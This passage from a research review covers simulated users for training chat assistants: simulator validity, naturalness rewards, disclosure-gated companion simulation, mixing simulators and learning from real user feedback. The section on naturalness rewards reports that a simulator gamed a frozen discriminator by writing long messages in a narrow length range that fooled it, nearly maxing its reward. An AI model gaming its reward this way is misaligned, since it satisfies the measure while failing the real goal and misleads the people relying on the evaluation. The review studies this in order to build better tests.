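UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator. Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning alone produced valid conversations 27.8% of the time. The older simulators' training data also included many conversations that end after one message, which put them at a disadvantage in a test with only longer ones.

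Reinforcement learning mostly improved how well the simulator kept to its goal. The evidence on naturalness is mixed. Pangram's average score rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, but the shared detector's score fell from 50.7% to 36.1%, and the score from the simulator's own detector fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. The overall pass rate still rose because a conversation passes if just one detector classifies it as human.

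Real users expressed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expressed 70% to 77%. UserLM-2.0 came closer to the human pattern, but it was still wordier than real users. It used 59 words per sub-goal, compared with 34 for real users and 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Even with a good simulator, keeping only the valid conversations can skew a dataset toward simple tasks. UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation 91% of the time when the user had one sub-goal and 12.6% of the time when the user had seven. If a developer started with equal numbers of both kinds of task, the filtered data would contain about seven simple conversations for every complex one. The developer would have to sample the complex tasks more often to restore the balance.

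Some real conversations also fail the test, mostly on quality and coverage. Some of these failures are measurement error, but people do sometimes send the same message twice, which the quality rule penalises. Gul and colleagues tested the simulator with only one assistant, and did not use it to train an assistant that people then tried.

### Why the wrong reward was worse than none

Gul and colleagues also trained versions with other naturalness rewards.

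| Naturalness reward | Passed naturalness test | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| LLM judge that picks the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| LLM judge that scores from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Frozen discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Without a naturalness reward, the simulator lost some of the human style it had learned in fine-tuning, because rewarding coverage favours messages that list everything. This did not train it towards any particular false idea of how people behave, but a flawed naturalness reward does, because the simulator scores higher by producing whatever the detector or judge mistakes for human behaviour.

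The frozen discriminator had been trained only on the simulator's early output. In initial experiments, the simulator reached nearly the full reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Its message lengths fell in a narrow range that fooled this discriminator, but other detectors easily identified the messages as simulated. The ConvApparel detector that was trained only on the prompted simulator had the same weakness when tested on the fine-tuned one.

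The LLM judges were poor at recognizing real users from the start. Even with the best of ten prompts, the judge that compared two conversations picked the real one only 71% of the time. Naturalness depends on how often users do things like send a three-word message or leave after an answer, and a judge can't learn those frequencies from a few examples. This judge was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger judge might do less damage.

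### Reacting to a bad assistant

A simulator can match its training conversations and still respond wrongly to a new assistant. This matters for preference data because developers often want to see how users react to replies that no logged assistant gave. ConvApparel makes it possible to test for this problem because it includes people's conversations with both a good and a bad shopping assistant. In the test, which the paper calls counterfactual validation, a simulator built from conversations with one assistant is paired with the other, and its behaviour should change the way people's behaviour does.

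In a Google Research post from April 2026, Meshi and colleagues wrote that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, while simulators built from human conversations adapted. In the reverse test, a version that drew its examples from conversations with the bad assistant adapted to the good one. Training on human turns, or showing the model similar human conversations, therefore reduces misplaced patience as well as assistant-like wording.

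The test covers one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop. People may react differently to an assistant that is wordy or repeats itself. The paper also leaves open how realistic a simulator has to be before an assistant trained with it serves people better.

### Details that the assistant has to earn

A simulator can't learn from human conversations how people respond to good behaviour if the people in those conversations rarely encountered it. This problem affects simulations of people talking to companion chatbots, which offer emotional support. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark published in August, introduced a simulated user who reveals personal matters only after the chatbot has shown empathy. In September, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set out the full rules for this simulated user in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*.

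The simulated user has a trust level from 0 to 4, which changes in response to the chatbot's latest reply. Below level 2, the simulated user reveals only surface facts. At levels 2 and 3 it may talk about feelings, and at level 4 it may talk about its deepest worries.

| Chatbot's reply | New trust level |
|---|---|
| Reflects the user's feeling accurately | At least 2 |
| Keeps doing so over two or more exchanges | At least 3, if already at 2 |
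| Responds well when the user shares a feeling | 4, if already at 3 |
| Is bland | At most 1 |
| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | One lower |

A chatbot therefore can't reach the deepest layer by asking more questions. After a lecture, the user also becomes guarded about the subject that was coming up, and may stay that way after trust returns. Oddly, under these rules, a bland reply at level 4 lowers trust to 1, while a lecture lowers it only to 3.

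The researchers tested each simulated user with a good chatbot and with one that broke the rules. A user scored 1 for talking about feelings only with the good one, −1 for doing so only with the bad one, and 0 for behaving the same way with both. An older model with 235 billion parameters and no special training averaged 0.09 in Chinese. A simulator trained only on real conversations scored 0.08, and one trained on synthetic conversations that followed the rules scored 0.61. A simulator could hardly learn to make this distinction from the real conversations, because raters had judged the chatbot good in only 2.28% of those they rated.

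It is less clear that people behave this way. Real users shared deeper matters more often after a gate would have opened, but the gates did not reliably predict how deep they eventually went. Five raters from the project team compared real and simulated messages side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one 37.8% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell them apart. The simulator's messages had also become too short, with 53.5% at eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1% of real ones.

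The same mechanism could suit other tasks. For example, a simulated applicant might reveal an awkward employment gap only after the assistant explains why it needs to know. The paper includes designs for other domains but no tests of them.

### Mixing simulators

Mixing simulators can add behaviour that one simulator lacks, which a filter can't do. Mehri and colleagues randomly chose one of two simulators for each conversation and measured how much the mix diverged from real users.

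| Pair | Coding: better one alone | Coding: mixed | Writing: better one alone | Writing: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8b | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

Mixing two simulators helps when each covers users that the other misses. If one is much less realistic, or both miss the same users, the mixture can be worse than the better simulator alone. Even the best mixtures stayed far from real users. Mixing makes the turns a little less alike, but if both simulators produce overly enthusiastic turns, the mixture will too.

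### Learning from real follow-ups

Developers can keep a real user's follow-up as the last message in the context and collect new replies to it. The simulator-free training described earlier did this and worked well on WildBench. Developers can also treat the follow-up as evidence about the reply before it, as *WildFeedback* (2024) did. *DRIFT* (2025) also learns from dissatisfied users.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Of these, 40.4% were new requests, 26.5% were further attempts with feedback, 4.8% were repeated prompts and 1.3% were praise. The rest were opening messages. Where a user had given feedback on a reply, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote that reply to address it. The rewrite was then paired as the chosen reply with the original as the rejected one.

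An LLM judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, and training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. When the researchers rewrote the replies without using the feedback, training still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. The feedback might have helped more if the researchers had kept the ChatGPT replies it was about instead of replacing them with Llama's.

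Not every follow-up is a verdict on the previous reply. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the underlying assumption as

E[ R(new reply) − R(old reply) | the follow-up contains feedback ] > 0,

where R is the reply's value to that user. The assumption concerns the average, and individual cases can break it. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the user may simply be moving on to the next step, or the user's goal may have changed. One training method partly protects itself against this noise. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows examples in which a follow-up unrelated to the reply produced almost no change in the model.

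Results from such data have varied. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the content of feedback helped on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, harder ones. Jin and colleagues gained only 2.5 points on their user-based test before filtering the rewrites with a reward model, and 23.4 afterwards. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trained a reward model that matched or beat conventional ones.

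The tests themselves may hide some of the benefit, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). When improving a reply, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with real users' feedback and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B's rate was 53% with feedback and 26% without. In cases where only the reply written with feedback fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred that reply just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. If reward models share this weakness, filtering with one could discard useful corrections. But the result is uncertain for real conversations, because the automatic check of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

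Much feedback also applies to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe may still have been good for other users. A language model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to all users who ask the same question. A developer who trains on the rest without knowing who the user is may teach the assistant one person's preferences.

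Selection bias is harder to correct because a person who got what they wanted, or gave up, usually leaves no follow-up. After the fifth turn, 83% of WildChat messages are further attempts with feedback, so long conversations mostly represent people willing to keep explaining. Spreading the data over more people helps somewhat. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from ten, and Peng and colleagues found that data from more users produced a stronger reward model.

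Privacy limits all of this work. Jin and colleagues summarised individual users' preferences from their past conversations, and left privacy-preserving personalisation to future work. Training a simulator on conversation logs doesn't remove the problem, because the simulator may reproduce private information from the logs, as Gul and colleagues warn.

### Checks for a dataset builder

The builder should first record whether a person or a model wrote each turn and, for a model, its version, its prompt and where its goal came from. The replies and labels need the same records. Without them, nobody can later remove the simulated follow-ups, or replace them with real ones and retrain. In logs, "person" means only that a person sent the message, since some users paste in chatbot text.

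The builder can then compare the simulated user turns with real logs from similar tasks. Useful statistics include message length, the share of messages with three words or fewer, how often users say thanks or repeat a message, how much of the request appears in the first message, and when the conversation ends. The builder should compare the full distribution of each statistic as well as its average. Comparing two halves of the real logs shows how much difference to expect by chance. A word-count classifier like the one that reached 92% on ConvApparel takes almost no compute, and the words it relies on show which habits need fixing. It should be given only the user's turns, because otherwise it may detect a change of assistant instead.

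The builder should then test the trained assistant with a second simulator, preferably one trained on human turns or from another model family, and check both the ranking of assistants and their scores. In the disclosure-gating study, using a prompted GPT-5.1 as the user moved none of the 12 chatbots by more than two places but raised every score by about half a point. Repeating the test with the original simulator and a new random seed shows how much the ranking shifts by chance, which was one place in that study.

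Two simulators can agree because they share a flaw, so the final check needs human participants. A small sample can reveal only large problems. With 100 independent comparisons between two assistants, the margin of error is about ten points, too wide to distinguish a 58% win rate from a tie. With 400, it is about five points. Several comparisons from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Participants should bring their own tasks where possible and be free to stop whenever they want.
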